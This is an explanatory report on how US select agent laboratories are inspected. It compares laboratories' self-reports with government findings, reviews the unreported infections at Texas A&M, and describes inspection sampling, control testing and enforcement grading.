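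About three fifths of the security findings (1,404) fell under the subsection on what the security plan must contain. The most common finding, recorded 268 times, was a deficiency in the procedures for telling the Responsible Official and the authorities about a suspected crime. Inspectors recorded only 60 findings on the three barriers around Tier 1 agents and 17 on unsecured freezers and other containers. A security finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone could steal a pathogen, and anyone who uses the gap between self-reports and inspections to measure that risk will overestimate it.

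A laboratory can find a missing procedure by comparing its plan with the regulation, without a security specialist or any equipment. This makes it harder to excuse the laboratories for overlooking so much.

#### Announced and unannounced visits

In full renewal inspections, CDC inspectors found a median of 13 problems when they gave notice and 22 when they did not. Across all types of visit, the median was 13 for announced visits and 10 for unannounced ones, but these two figures are not directly comparable because inspectors made about two thirds of the unannounced visits only to verify that a laboratory had resolved earlier findings.

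Even this comparison is weak, because only 11 of the 273 renewal inspections were unannounced. The CDC had no formal policy for deciding which inspections to leave unannounced, and inspectors may have picked laboratories they already had doubts about. HHS OIG suggested that the CDC analyse whether unannounced visits work better for certain types of inspection.

In the 2018 study, 14 of the 20 laboratories also told their own staff about internal inspections in advance, between two days and three months ahead, mostly to make sure the right people would be there. Three gave no warning because they did not want staff to rearrange their work areas first.

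#### Years without a reported incident

Laboratories must also tell the government immediately about any theft, loss or release of a select agent. HHS OIG found that 201 of the 275 entities, or 73%, reported no such event in three years. The other 74 reported 341 events, including 56 from a single entity. None of the events were reported as thefts. Most were releases, such as spills, and one made a worker ill.

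CDC officials told HHS OIG that entities that had reported nothing for several years might be under-reporting, and might pose more of a risk than those that did report. This is plausible because even small mishaps are reportable. One laboratory reported a torn glove after work with Ebola virus, and another reported a broken lid on a frozen vial. A busy laboratory would struggle to go three years without any such event, but one that only stores a few vials could do so. HHS OIG did not break down the reports by how much work each laboratory did. The 201 entities that reported nothing probably include both careful laboratories and ones that failed to report incidents, in unknown proportions.

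The absence of reported thefts is not very reassuring either. Laboratories reported 24 losses that were inventory discrepancies, such as vials that the database listed but staff could not find. A theft would probably first show up as this kind of discrepancy, and only if the laboratory counted its vials and reported the result.

### Earlier audits of 23 laboratories

A security plan is a self-report as well. Two rounds of audits compared such plans with practice soon after the national rules took effect.

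For HHS OIG's *Summary Report on Universities' Compliance With Select Agent Regulations* (2006), auditors visited 15 universities in 2004. They toured laboratories, tested some security procedures, and asked lead researchers about their work to see whether it matched university policy. They also reviewed the records of 344 people approved to handle select agents. Eleven of the 15 universities broke the rules in at least one of five areas. The most common problem was poor inventory or access records, which auditors found at eight universities.

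All 15 universities had a security plan, but five did not carry out all the access procedures in theirs. One university's plan called for guards, but they were not always at their posts. Another university did not always issue the visitor badges that its plan required, and a third had never installed its planned identification system.

The plans also omitted other weaknesses. Four universities had not looked for threats systematically or had overlooked some, so they missed problems such as laboratory doors left unlocked when researchers were away and fire alarms that unlocked the doors when triggered. One university disputed the auditors' finding on its inventory, although it had not verified that inventory for eight years.

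HHS OIG's *Summary Report on State, Local, Private, and Commercial Laboratories' Compliance* (2008) describes similar audits of eight other laboratories, carried out in 2005. All eight broke the rules in at least one area, most often in their security plans. In one case, a courier left a select agent at the loading dock of an unrelated organization next door. Someone there carried the package to the laboratory's reception area and handed it to an employee. Neither person had approval to handle it. One laboratory's plan did not cover misdeliveries, although its Responsible Official knew they were a risk.

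In all, 19 of the 23 laboratories failed in some respect. The group is too small to give a national rate, and the rules were new at the time. However, the CDC said in its response to the university audits that their results generally agreed with those of its own inspections.

### The unreported infections at Texas A&M

All these comparisons depend on an outsider finding what the laboratory did not report. Government inspectors and auditors both visited Texas A&M University without learning that a researcher there had caught a disease from a select agent.

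On 9 February 2006, the researcher was infected with *Brucella* while cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne bacteria. She had long experience with tuberculosis bacteria but was neither trained nor authorized to work with *Brucella*. GAO testified to Congress in October 2007 that she fell ill more than six weeks after being infected and that a state laboratory confirmed the infection in April 2006. The university was required to report the infection to the CDC immediately but did not. It also failed to report blood tests suggesting that several other workers had been exposed to *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever.

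GAO's staff visited the university in November 2006 as part of a study of high-containment laboratories and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the incidents were present, but none mentioned them.

CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) credits the Sunshine Project, a small non-profit advocacy group in Austin that monitored the safety of biodefence research, with bringing the case to light. The group learned of the infections from documents it had requested under freedom-of-information law. GAO gives the same order of events, though it relies on the group's word that its demands for records pushed the university into reporting the *Brucella* case.

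The CDC stopped the university's select agent work on 30 June 2007 and sent 18 investigators in late July. They found that three vials were missing, that researchers had run experiments without approval, and that people without clearance had gained access to select agents at least seven times. The security plan was not based on an assessment of the site's own risks.

Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny* describes three years of earlier CDC inspections there that found many security problems but missed the infection. GAO added that the routine 2006 inspection also did not detect the unauthorized experiments or the missing agents and animals.

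How much blame the inspectors deserve for missing the infection depends on when the routine inspection took place, which GAO gives as 22 February 2006 in one passage and April 2006 in another. The researcher still felt well in February and nobody knew she was infected, but in April she was ill and the university could have told the inspectors. Fierce Biotech's account, in which an employee was at home sick during the inspection, fits the later date.

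An inspector who tours the rooms and reads the files will not find an infection that nobody has written down. Members of Congress asked why an advocacy group, the Sunshine Project, had discovered the case before the CDC did. GAO's Sushil Sharma replied that inspectors depend on documentation and honest reporting of incidents, according to CIDRAP's *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs*. The Sunshine Project had an advantage because it requested records that the university had made for other purposes.

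#### Misunderstanding or concealment

University officials said they had thought they had to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure. This is credible for Q fever, because about half of the people infected with *Coxiella burnetii* show no symptoms, and raised antibodies cannot be used to determine when or where someone was exposed. One of the workers had recently come from a clinical laboratory in China where the bacterium was present. The CDC still believed that the exposures had happened at Texas A&M, but its officials agreed with GAO that the term "exposure" needed a clear definition.

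The explanation does not cover the *Brucella* case, which was a confirmed illness and so reportable even on the university's own reading. Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports* notes that officials cited university policy to explain their silence about Q fever but gave no reason for the late *Brucella* report. They had also failed to answer GAO's direct question. The university later gave GAO an investigation report on the *Brucella* case that was dated June 2006 but discussed events from 2007, without explaining the discrepancy.

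No court or agency established that this was concealment, though it looks like it. In 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, which CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* describes as the largest fine for select agent violations up to that time. According to HHS OIG's record of penalties, every party to such a settlement contested the allegations and denied liability.

### Why the reports differ

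A laboratory's report can omit problems that an inspector finds for at least five reasons. The rules may be unclear, the laboratory may examine too little, or its staff may lack the skill to spot a problem, be reluctant to record it, or hide it. Each reason calls for a different remedy, and some are easier to tell apart from the available evidence than others.

Unclear rules were part of the cause. The government had not published a clear list of the sections that an internal inspection must cover, and HHS OIG learned of the ten required sections from CDC officials. Of the 24 inspectors, 21 said that unclear requirements or insufficient training made it harder for them to oversee internal inspections. CDC inspectors cited eight of the 20 laboratories for leaving sections out, although HHS OIG found that none of the 20 had documented all ten. Eleven of the 21 laboratories complained that inspectors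 applied the requirement inconsistently, and one Responsible Official had received a citation for something that earlier inspectors had accepted.

This confusion helps explain why the laboratories' checks were narrow in scope. Only eight laboratories documented a check of their Responsible Official's duties, perhaps because the requirement was unclear. The confusion explains much less about Security, since the programme's manual already required a yearly review of the security plan and 17 laboratories had paperwork on the subject. The 2019 policy statement has since reduced the required list to four sections, so laboratories today have a clearer and shorter task than the ones HHS OIG studied.

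The remaining causes are harder to separate. Fifteen of the 24 inspectors said internal inspections were not always thorough enough, and nine of the 15 said the inspections lacked rigour. Some of the nine thought laboratories saw the inspections as an administrative burden, while others pointed to the limits of self-policing and an unwillingness to report bad results. HHS OIG did not count how many held each view. These are also inspectors' opinions, and inspectors' own work looks better when laboratories miss problems.

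The reasons GAO listed for laboratories not reporting accidents include bad publicity, closer scrutiny from the bodies that fund the research, and a general belief that an infected worker is almost always to blame. But these reasons are not evidence that any particular laboratory withheld information. If a laboratory's form lists no security problems and an inspector then finds one, the form does not show whether the staff overlooked the problem, did not recognize it, or decided to leave it out.

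The type of problem may partly indicate why a laboratory missed it. Lack of skill is a reasonable explanation for missing a weak alarm circuit, which people without technical training may not notice. If a laboratory fails to notice that its plan lacks a required paragraph, lack of time or care is a more likely explanation than lack of skill. Only three of the 21 laboratories cited shortages of time, expertise or staff as a challenge.

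To tell an accidental omission from a deliberate one, a checker needs a second record that shows what the laboratory knew and when. At Texas A&M, medical records and internal correspondence could show this. For a faulty door alarm, the second record might be a repair order from the month before an internal inspection that recorded no faults. The order would prove that somebody knew about the fault, but not that the person who filled in the inspection form did.

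A false statement is easier to prove than an omission because a checker can compare the statement with the facts. According to HHS OIG's penalty record for 2009, a Missouri company paid $110,000 to settle allegations that included having sent documents to the CDC indicating that two transfers of select agents had not yet happened, when it already had the agents. It too denied liability, but a delivery record could show whether the documents were false. The 2018 study had no comparable record for its 20 laboratories, so its results don't show how many of the 83 missed problems the laboratories already knew about.

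## Carrying out an inspection

Federal Select Agent Program inspections last from one day to two weeks, according to the program's *Inspections Planning and Logistics* (2018), a set of slides for Responsible Officials. CDC says they usually take about three days. Inspectors cannot check every lock and record in that time, so they have to choose what to examine, and they should not leave that choice to the laboratory.

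Inspectors also have to watch for controls that only look sound. A hollow control exists but has no effect, such as a camera whose pictures nobody watches. A staged control works only during the visit, such as a guard posted at a usually empty desk for the week.

### Reading the registration and plans

Before a visit, FSAP's inspectors read the laboratory's registration, which lists its rooms, agents, people and work. They also read its plans, its previous inspection reports, and its reports of transfers, losses and repairs. Where relevant, they look up the researchers' federal grants and publications to learn more about the work.

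Publications are useful because researchers write them for other scientists, not inspectors. Suppose a laboratory's registration covers only storage of the plague bacterium, but its lead researcher has published an experiment on infected mice. The work may have taken place at another registered site, and the inspector can ask which one.

The inspector should turn the plan's claims into things to look for. If the plan says that an officer watches the alarm panel at all hours, the inspector's checklist can include visiting the panel, asking who is on duty and seeing last month's rota. A plan that only repeats the regulation, promising to "secure freezers against unauthorized access", gives the inspector nothing to look for because it names no lock and no person. Such a plan is often the first sign that a control exists only on paper. Other signs are a contact list full of people who have left,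 or a floor plan that differs from the one in the registration.

The inspector should read the laboratory's internal inspection reports the same way. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Annual Inspection Guidance* asks laboratories to check, among other things, whether emergency equipment is available and functional. If the only entry is "equipment present", the inspector should ask who last switched the equipment on.

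### Choosing the type of visit

FSAP has six types of inspection. The table gives the counts for 2023 from the Federal Select Agent Program's overview slides.

| Type | What inspectors review | Inspections in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The parts of the registration with the highest risk of non-compliance, often including repairs after earlier findings | 101 |
| Renewal | The whole programme, with every registered room and all documents, typically every three years | 83 |
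| Amendment assessment | A change to the registration, such as a new laboratory room | 11 |
| Maximum containment | Level 4 laboratories and the documents specific to work there | 8 |
| New entity | The application, rooms and documents of a laboratory that wants to register | 4 |
| Compliance | Rooms and documents, with a focus on compliance problems | 1 |

The rows add up to 208, but the slides give a total of 198. One visit can serve two purposes, such as a renewal and a check of a level 4 laboratory, so some visits are probably counted in more than one row.

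In 2024, the latest year with an annual report, the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections. The CDC office carried out 119 alone, the agricultural office carried out 24 alone, and the two carried out 53 jointly. The mix of inspection types may have differed from 2023, since the programme approved only 21 renewals in 2024.

The Federal Select Agent Program's summary for 2025 counts inspection reports instead of inspections. It lists 164 final reports, of which seven were for 2024 inspections, and another 12 were pending at the end of the year. This implies about 169 inspections in 2025. A gap in government funding limited the programme's work from 1 October to 12 November, which may explain part of the drop.

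The CDC office uses a complexity score to decide how often to visit a laboratory. The criteria include the laboratory's size and compliance history, and whether it holds Tier 1 agents, works with animals or grows agents on a large scale. Between renewals, the office will probably visit a laboratory every year if it scores 100 or more, and only once if it scores less. The agricultural office inspects all its laboratories annually, and level 4 laboratories also have annual inspections.

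A renewal inspection covers everything, so inspectors have little time for each item. A verification visit is shorter and involves fewer documents, so the team can examine the repairs more closely. But the laboratory knows which problems were in its last report and may have worked only on those. The team can guard against this by also checking a few items from outside the last report, chosen at random on the day.

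Inspections can also be remote, or hybrid, with a remote part followed by a visit. Reading plans and logs remotely saves time and travel, but a remote inspector sees the rooms, at best, through a camera that the laboratory's staff point. The CDC office tends to use remote inspections between renewals for laboratories that hold no agents at the time or only store them. This makes sense for a laboratory with no agents, but at a storage site it could mean that no government inspector checks in person that the freezers are locked for up to three years, until the next renewal.

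### Deciding whether to give notice

FSAP may legally inspect without notice, but it announces its renewal inspections. It contacts the Responsible Official up to six months ahead with possible dates. One to two months ahead, the lead inspector starts planning which documents to review and whom to interview, and the team settles the agenda in the last three weeks. On-site verification visits may be unannounced, although the laboratory may get a call the day before.

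Announcing an inspection in advance has advantages. The people who understand the ventilation or the alarm system will be there, the records will be ready, and the laboratory can schedule work for the inspectors to watch. The CDC office has aimed to leave about 30% of its inspections unannounced. In 2013 and 2014 only 9% were unannounced, because the office wanted more staff present while it explained newly revised rules, according to HHS OIG. In 2015 the share was 40%.

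The argument against announcing inspections is that the laboratory can tidy up first. The inspectors' findings from 2013 to 2015 suggest that unannounced renewal inspections turn up more problems, but they rest on very few cases. Estimating how long a laboratory would need to stage each control is a more dependable way to judge how much notice matters. Staff can close a propped door in a second and add a missing signature in a minute, but arranging overdue training takes days, and nobody can fit alarms across a whole floor overnight. Inspectors on an announced visit can therefore confirm that the alarms are present, but they learn little about whether people usually prop the door open.

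FSAP's renewal inspections are its most complete, but it announces them, so laboratories have the longest time to prepare for them. An inspector can keep some surprise by announcing the dates and subjects but not the particular rooms, people and records. FSAP can also use a hybrid inspection, announcing the remote part but not the visit.

An unannounced team needs to prepare for entry on its own. Laboratories may ask visitors for identification, protective equipment, and proof of vaccinations or a tuberculosis test, and they list these requirements in their registration. A team that arrives without the right documents may be held at reception for hours, while staff learn that it is there.

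### Picking the team

The CDC office inspects laboratories whose agents threaten only people, and the agricultural office inspects those whose agents threaten only animals or plants. If a laboratory is registered for both kinds of agent, the two offices normally inspect it together.

The Department of Agriculture inspects CDC's own registered laboratories so that CDC does not regulate itself. The CDC office also refers possible violations at these laboratories to its counterpart at the Department of Agriculture, and HHS OIG found that it made such referrals about one CDC laboratory between 2013 and 2015. This arrangement removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the inspectors are not complete outsiders, because the two offices run the programme together and a harsh report on a CDC laboratory could strain that partnership.

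The team also needs security skills. CDC inspection officials admitted to GAO in 2009 that inspectors' training had focused on safety, and an inspector with that training may not notice that a camera points at the wrong side of a door. At least one team member should know alarms and access systems, and another should be able to read the configuration of the computers that run them. FSAP assigns each team member specific tasks, such as reviewing records or drafting the report, and requires training before anyone inspects.

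Some laboratories have reported differences in inspectors' skills and approach, according to an internal review that CDC's director ordered in 2015 (summarized in CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*). The reviewers recommended identifying the checklist tasks that inspectors can count or measure, and concentrating extra training and more specific instructions on the tasks that need judgement. In its 2018 study of internal inspections, HHS OIG also recommended more training for CDC's inspectors and clearer procedures for judging compliance.

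A lead inspector can measure the variation with little effort by having two inspectors walk the same rooms and mark the same 20 items without conferring. If they differ on six items, they agree on only 70%, and readers should be wary of using such marks to compare laboratories. The items they differ on also show which definitions need work.

Another choice is between inspectors who know the site and those who have never seen it. A returning inspector may remember, for example, that the storeroom had a second door. A newcomer is more likely to ask why that door is always unlocked, and has no earlier approval to defend. A team with one of each gets some of both advantages.

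### Walking through

FSAP's inspectors usually tour the laboratories first and review records towards the end. Seeing the rooms early gives the laboratory less time to rearrange them and lets inspectors form an impression before reading how things are supposed to be. But the records may leave inspectors with questions about a room they have already left, so they should keep some time on the last day to go back.

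The inspection team's arrival tests visitor screening. If a receptionist lets the team in without checking them, the screening procedure is not being followed, even if it is in the security plan. A strict check is weaker evidence that staff normally follow the procedure if the laboratory was expecting the inspectors.

Inside, the inspector should walk every route to the agent, including service corridors and emergency exits, not only the one the host chooses. Signs of use help distinguish working controls from those that exist only for show. A visitor log in regular use has gaps, different inks and bad handwriting. Twelve months of neat entries in the same ink may be a clean copy of the original log or a recent fabrication. If equipment is new, the inspector should ask for the invoice and find out what protected the room before, although new equipment isn't suspicious in itself.

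Tours by the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) include an inventory check. Inspectors should pick entries from the inventory and look for the vials, which will reveal missing material, and also pick vials from the freezer and look for their entries, which will reveal unrecorded material. Both problems occur in practice. In 2024 FSAP notified the Federal Bureau of Investigation of nine losses. The laboratory later recovered the material in one case, and the other eight were due to record-keeping, such as staff using up or destroying an agent without updating the inventory. Two further notifications concerned agents found outside registered space or missing from the inventory.

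The rules require a complete audit of stored agents only when a collection moves, a lead researcher arrives or leaves, or a theft or loss occurs. At a laboratory where none of these has happened recently, the inspector's count may be the first thorough one in years.

According to the programme's 2018 slides, inspections should start after the laboratory's usual opening time and finish before it closes. This is considerate and keeps the right staff on hand, but it means that inspectors normally see a laboratory when it is full of people. Tier 1 laboratories must restrict access outside business hours, and their intrusion alarms matter most when the rooms are empty. An inspector would learn more about these controls from one evening visit, or a brief check at seven in the morning, than from another hour at midday.

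### Watching people work

Staff may know a well-written procedure and still not follow it. The inspector can ask for a demonstration or watch ordinary work. A demonstration can be scheduled and shows whether staff know the procedure. Watching ordinary work shows what they usually do, but the inspector may wait a long time before anything relevant happens.

Entry to a registered room is worth watching because it happens often and the rules on it are clear. Staff may not share keycards, and cleaners or repairers without government approval need a continuous escort wherever they might reach an agent. People tend to behave better when someone is watching, so if an inspector stands in the corridor for half an hour and sees a scientist lend a card to a colleague, that is strong evidence of a weak control. Seeing no breach in that time is only weak evidence that the control works.

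Staged work often looks too smooth or slightly awkward. A technician who reads each step from a new laminated card may never have followed the procedure before. The inspector can interrupt with an ordinary complication, such as a colleague who has forgotten an access card, and ask what the technician would do next.

### Interviewing

FSAP's inspectors ask for the most knowledgeable person on each subject, and before announced visits they discuss interview candidates with the Responsible Official. An inspector should interview the security manager about how the alarm system is meant to work and why the laboratory designed it that way. The inspector should also choose someone from the night-shift rota and ask what happened the last time the alarm went off.

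The rules require laboratory staff to accompany inspectors only in areas that need an escort, so an inspector can talk to most people without their manager present. This matters because staff might not contradict a superior, and because a group can keep silent together, as officials at Texas A&M did in 2006 when GAO asked them about infections.

Questions about events work better than questions about rules. An employee can answer "Do you report lost cards?" with a simple yes, while "Who last lost a card, and what happened?" calls for a name, a date and a story, all of which the inspector can compare with the log. If three people give the same answer in nearly the same words, they may have rehearsed it, since honest accounts of the same event usually differ in the details.

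The inspector can also ask whether staff know how to raise a concern outside the laboratory. Under the eCFR, the Responsible Official must give staff the contact details of two government hotlines that take anonymous reports. The hotlines received one report about select agent work in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015. So few reports may mean that staff have little to complain about, or that they don't know about the hotlines or don't trust them. If a technician can't say where to find the contact details, the second explanation is more likely at that site.

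### Examining records

Records are the inspector's main evidence for the days between visits. There are usually too many to read, so the inspector takes a sample and has to know how much they can conclude from it. The programme's inspection slides list the documents laboratories should prepare but give no sample sizes. The inspector can work these out on site with simple arithmetic.

#### How many to draw

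Suppose 5% of a large set of training records are bad, meaning that they are missing, unsigned or out of date. The chance that one record drawn at random is good is then 0.95. The chance that two are both good is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that *n* are all good is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The inspector wants that chance to be 5% or less, so that there is at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more bad records. Solving for *n* gives:

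n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − bad share)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the inspector rounds the result up. With 95% confidence and a bad share of 5%, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the inspector draws 59 records. The inspector needs 299 records if the bad share is 1%, and 29 if it is 10%.

The formula assumes that the set is much larger than the sample. In a small set, each good record that the inspector removes raises the share of bad ones among the rest, so a smaller sample will do. If the set has *N* records and *D* of them are bad, a close approximation is:

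n ≈ [1 − (1 − confidence)^(1/D)] × [N − (D − 1)/2]

The table applies this to sets in which 5% of the records are bad, again with 95% confidence.

| Records in the set | Bad records | Records to draw |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 31 |
| 100 | 5 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 |
| Very many | 5% | 59 |

Once a set of records is large, its size hardly affects how many the inspector needs to sample. An inspector who always takes 10% will draw too few from 100 records and more than necessary from 10,000. Sampling saves little work in very small sets. Finding a single bad record among 100 with 95% confidence requires checking 95 of them, so the inspector might as well read them all.

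#### What a clean sample proves

If the inspector draws 59 records and all are good, probably fewer than 5% of the laboratory's records are bad, because a laboratory with 5% or more bad records would pass this test less than one time in 20. The laboratory could still have some bad records, since one with 1% bad records would pass more than half the time.

A clean sample also doesn't show that the records are true. A signature on a training form, for example, proves only that somebody signed it. To check whether a record is true, the inspector has to compare it with another that different people made for a different purpose. For staff who have left, three dates should agree: the departure date in the personnel files, the day the laboratory cancelled the keycard, and the day it told the government that the person's access had ended. If a laboratory cancels old keycards in a batch just before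 an inspection, its current permissions will be correct, but the cancellation dates won't match the dates when staff left.

A random sample is also unlikely to find a single serious event. If a door log has 12,000 entries and one is connected to a theft, a sample of 59 has about a 1 in 200 chance of including it. To find such an event, the inspector should read every high-risk entry, such as those made at night or by people who later resigned. Better still, the inspector can use a computer to compare the whole log with the list of approved people. These targeted checks supplement the random sample, and the inspector should report their results separately, because the share of bad records among the riskiest entries is not an estimate of the share in the whole log.

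If the sample of 59 contains a bad record, the inspector cannot rule out that 5% of all the records are bad. Replacing that record with another draw, or dismissing it as a one-off, invalidates the calculation. An inspector who will tolerate one bad record must decide that before sampling and draw 93 records instead of 59.

#### Why the inspector must draw the sample

The formulas hold only if every record has the same chance of selection. If the laboratory picks the 59 records, it can hand over only good ones and pass even when 300 of its 1,000 records are bad. This can happen without dishonesty, because a helpful administrator who is asked for "some examples" is likely to choose the tidiest folder.

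The inspector therefore needs a complete list first, if possible from a source outside the laboratory's training office. FSAP has such a list of people, because its own database includes everyone with approved access. The inspector numbers the names, draws random numbers with a calculator or phone, and asks for those people's records straight away. If a record is missing, the inspector counts it as bad and does not draw a substitute.

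FSAP encourages laboratories to upload plans, certificates and internal inspection checklists before the visit, which saves time. The inspector should not share the names in a sample in advance, because the laboratory could then fix those people's records before the visit. If a requested file arrives the next morning, the inspector should note the delay and, for an electronic file, check when it was last modified.

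### Testing controls

A functional test exercises a control while someone observes the result. For example, someone opens an alarmed door after telling the control room supervisor, and the inspector watches the panel. The inspector chooses how realistic to make the test. A surprise test shows more about the people on duty, but sending armed responders to an alarm they believe is real could get someone hurt. At least one person in charge on each side should know about the test and be able to stop it.

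The inspector can check a Tier 1 laboratory's alarm response against the 15-minute limit, which runs from the alarm to the responders' arrival at the first barrier. Suppose a laboratory's file records five drills, in which responders arrived after 9, 11, 12, 14 and 19 minutes. On the summary page, the laboratory gives an average of 13 minutes and concludes that it meets the limit.

The average is correct, but the conclusion is wrong because the rule sets a maximum. It calls for the laboratory to determine that the response time "will not exceed 15 minutes", and one of the five responses took longer. The Federal Select Agent Program's security guidance may encourage this mistake by advising laboratories to get "typical response times" from the responders. An inspector should ask for every response time in the file and look at the slowest.

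This laboratory may still comply, because the regulation allows either a response within the time limit or barriers that delay an intruder long enough. The recorded response time is 19 minutes, so the barriers would have to delay an intruder for at least 19 minutes after the alarm. In practice the delay needs to be somewhat longer, because the response time is measured only until responders reach the first barrier, and they may still have to get to the room. The inspector should ask how the laboratory estimated the delay and who checked the estimate.

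Laboratories with foot-and-mouth disease virus or rinderpest virus cannot use the alternative because they need armed responders on site who arrive within five minutes, according to the eCFR. All five drills would have failed at such a laboratory.

The inspector should also establish why the fifth drill took 19 minutes. If it was the only one held at night, the laboratory's response may be fast by day but slow whenever the building is empty. If the four fast drills all took place on weekday mornings and the police knew about them in advance, they show how quickly officers can arrive when they are expecting the call. A laboratory can also understate its response time by accident if it starts the clock when the guard telephones the police instead of when the alarm sounds.

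Even five prompt arrivals in a row would be weak evidence that responders are usually on time. By the sampling formula, a site where they were late 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result. If responders were late 20% of the time, the laboratory would need 14 drills to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one late arrival. The rules require only one drill or exercise a year, and it need not test the response to an alarm.

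Records of real alarms can fill this gap. Most of the alarms will have been false, but someone still had to respond, and the conditions were not staged. The programme's guidance warns that police may stop taking a site's alarms seriously if many are false, and the arrival times would show whether this has happened. The inspector can compare the alarm log with the police force's record of arrivals, which the laboratory does not control.

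Drill records can be unreliable. The regulation requires them to describe how the drill tested the plan, note any problems and corrective action, and name the laboratory's participants. It does not expressly require arrival times, so the inspector may have to request them. Reports that list no problems year after year suggest that the drills were too easy or that each report was copied from the previous year's. Asking a listed participant where they stood during the drill can settle whether it took place.

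Some controls are unsafe to test. For example, cutting the power to a working level 4 laboratory to see whether its doors stay locked would put people at risk. The inspector can instead test one lock on an empty room, or attend when engineers shut down the power for maintenance. The inspector should record which locks the test covered.

### The closing briefing

At the end of the visit, FSAP's inspectors brief the laboratory's management on what they observed, and a written report follows. Inspectors can present every observation at the briefing or save the doubtful ones for the report. Presenting everything lets the laboratory correct factual mistakes while both sides are still on site and can check them together. Inspectors should tell managers that some observations may turn out not to breach any rule, because managers will start spending money to fix whatever problems they hear about.

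Each observation should state what the inspector saw, where and when, and which requirement it concerns. For example, "Door 214 did not lock on three of five attempts on Tuesday afternoon" is more useful than "Door security needs improvement" because the laboratory can tell what to repair and a later inspector can repeat the test.

Laboratories often produce missing documents or announce quick repairs at the briefing. The inspector should accept any late document, note when it arrived, and keep the original observation. Repairing a lock on Thursday doesn't change the fact that it was broken on Tuesday, or explain why nobody in the laboratory had noticed the fault.

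The inspector should also read out what the team did not check, so that nobody assumes an unmentioned control was approved. The notes for the report should list the rooms the team skipped and the controls it saw but did not test. They should also give the size of each sample and the numbers drawn, so that another inspector can pull the same records.

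## Grading findings, checking repairs, and what inspections have missed

After the closing briefing, FSAP's staff review the inspectors' observations and the documents collected on site, decide which observations show a breach of a rule, and grade each breach by severity. They consult the programme's leaders and lawyers when a rule's meaning is unclear. What happens to the laboratory depends largely on the grades, the number of findings, and any repeat findings.

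### The three severity grades

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* defines three grades of inspection finding. A low finding is a departure from safe and secure practice that is unlikely to pose an immediate threat. A moderate finding could become a threat if the laboratory leaves it uncorrected. A serious finding is an immediate threat or shows that the laboratory needs systemic improvement.

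| Grade | Example from the security rules | Example from other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The security plan does not describe shipping and receiving procedures | The inventory contains copying errors |
| Moderate | An intruder could get past a false ceiling without special tools | The laboratory did not carry out its yearly internal inspection |
| Serious | The laboratory let someone without government approval reach a select agent | The inventory is so inaccurate that nobody can account for the material |

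Inspectors can also record a "general concern" about something that breaks no rule yet but could lead to a breach. The laboratory does not have to respond to it.

From 2019 to 2023, the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) graded 3,446 findings, according to its *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*. It rated 2,582 (75%) as low, 700 (20%) as moderate and 164 (5%) as serious.

Serious findings fell from 56 in 2019 to 12 in 2022, which the Federal Select Agent Program presented as a 79% decrease, but they rose to 28 in 2023. Inspection methods also changed over this period. Only four of the 404 inspections in 2021 and 2022 were unannounced, compared with 90 of 189 in 2019 and 81 of 198 in 2023, and many were partly or wholly remote. The programme's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* (2023) warned that remote work had shifted inspectors' attention towards plans and records,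 so changes in the number of findings might not be real trends. The programme also gives an average of 3.1 findings per inspection in 2023, down from 4.2 in 2019, but its own totals for 2023 work out at 3.9.

Grading findings one at a time can understate the risk they pose together. FSAP lists an out-of-date record of approved staff as a low finding, but if the guard at the door relies on that record, a dismissed employee who is still listed may be able to walk in. The yearly drill might reveal the error, but failing to hold it is also a low finding. Before settling the grades, inspectors should trace each route to the agent and ask which findings an intruder could use together.

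### From corrective action to revocation

A laboratory must correct every departure in the report. Beyond that, FSAP chooses from the steps in the table. It does not have to take them in order, and it can go straight to suspension if a finding is dangerous enough.

| Step | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Increased monitoring | Certain findings, or a history of repeated ones | FSAP follows the repairs closely and may make extra visits |
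| Corrective action plan | Several serious, moderate or repeated findings that indicate systemic failure | The laboratory agrees a timetable for repairs and reports its progress |
| Immediate action | A serious danger that a prompt stop or change can reduce | FSAP sets conditions and a deadline, and may halt work with one agent, by one researcher or in one area |
| Suspension | Imminent danger to health or security | All work with select agents stops, and the laboratory may only store them |
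| Revocation | The laboratory is unwilling or unable to comply and poses a threat, or cannot keep agents secure even in storage | The laboratory loses its registration |

Security triggers for immediate action include a Tier 1 agent without the three barriers around it, and unapproved people who both control entry and have access to agents. Safety triggers include a broken decontamination system and a level 3 laboratory without inward airflow. FSAP issued 34 immediate actions from 2019 to 2023, about one for every five serious findings, so a serious grade does not mean that work stopped.

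The scale of a breach can determine the enforcement step. Going by FSAP's examples, one registered researcher handling an agent in an unregistered room would call for immediate action, and several doing so would call for suspension. FSAP also lists one unauthorized transfer to another laboratory as a serious finding, multiple such transfers as grounds for suspension, and recurrent shipments to an unregistered recipient as grounds for revocation.

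A corrective action plan is voluntary, but a laboratory that declines one must resolve all its findings within 30 days of receiving the report. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Compliance Infographics*, the plan must give target dates and explain how the laboratory will fix each problem. A laboratory that breaks the agreement risks suspension.

These plans can take many months to complete. The laboratory where CDC inspectors recorded 55 problems in June 2015 entered a plan that November and completed it in October 2016, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. Another laboratory took 17 months and replaced its Responsible Official during that time. A plan does not by itself stop work, so anyone relying on a laboratory under one should ask what protects the agents until the repairs are finished.

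FSAP can also refer a case to another agency at several of these steps. It refers every suspension to investigators who can seek civil penalties, and it may refer laboratories that submit false information or repeat the same breaches. Suspected crimes, such as knowingly submitting a false document, go to the Federal Bureau of Investigation. As of 2024, the maximum civil penalty per violation was $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an entity, according to CDC's *Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance*. From 2013 to 2015, the CDC office took formal compliance action against 14% of its entities, and HHS OIG found that most of these actions were referrals.

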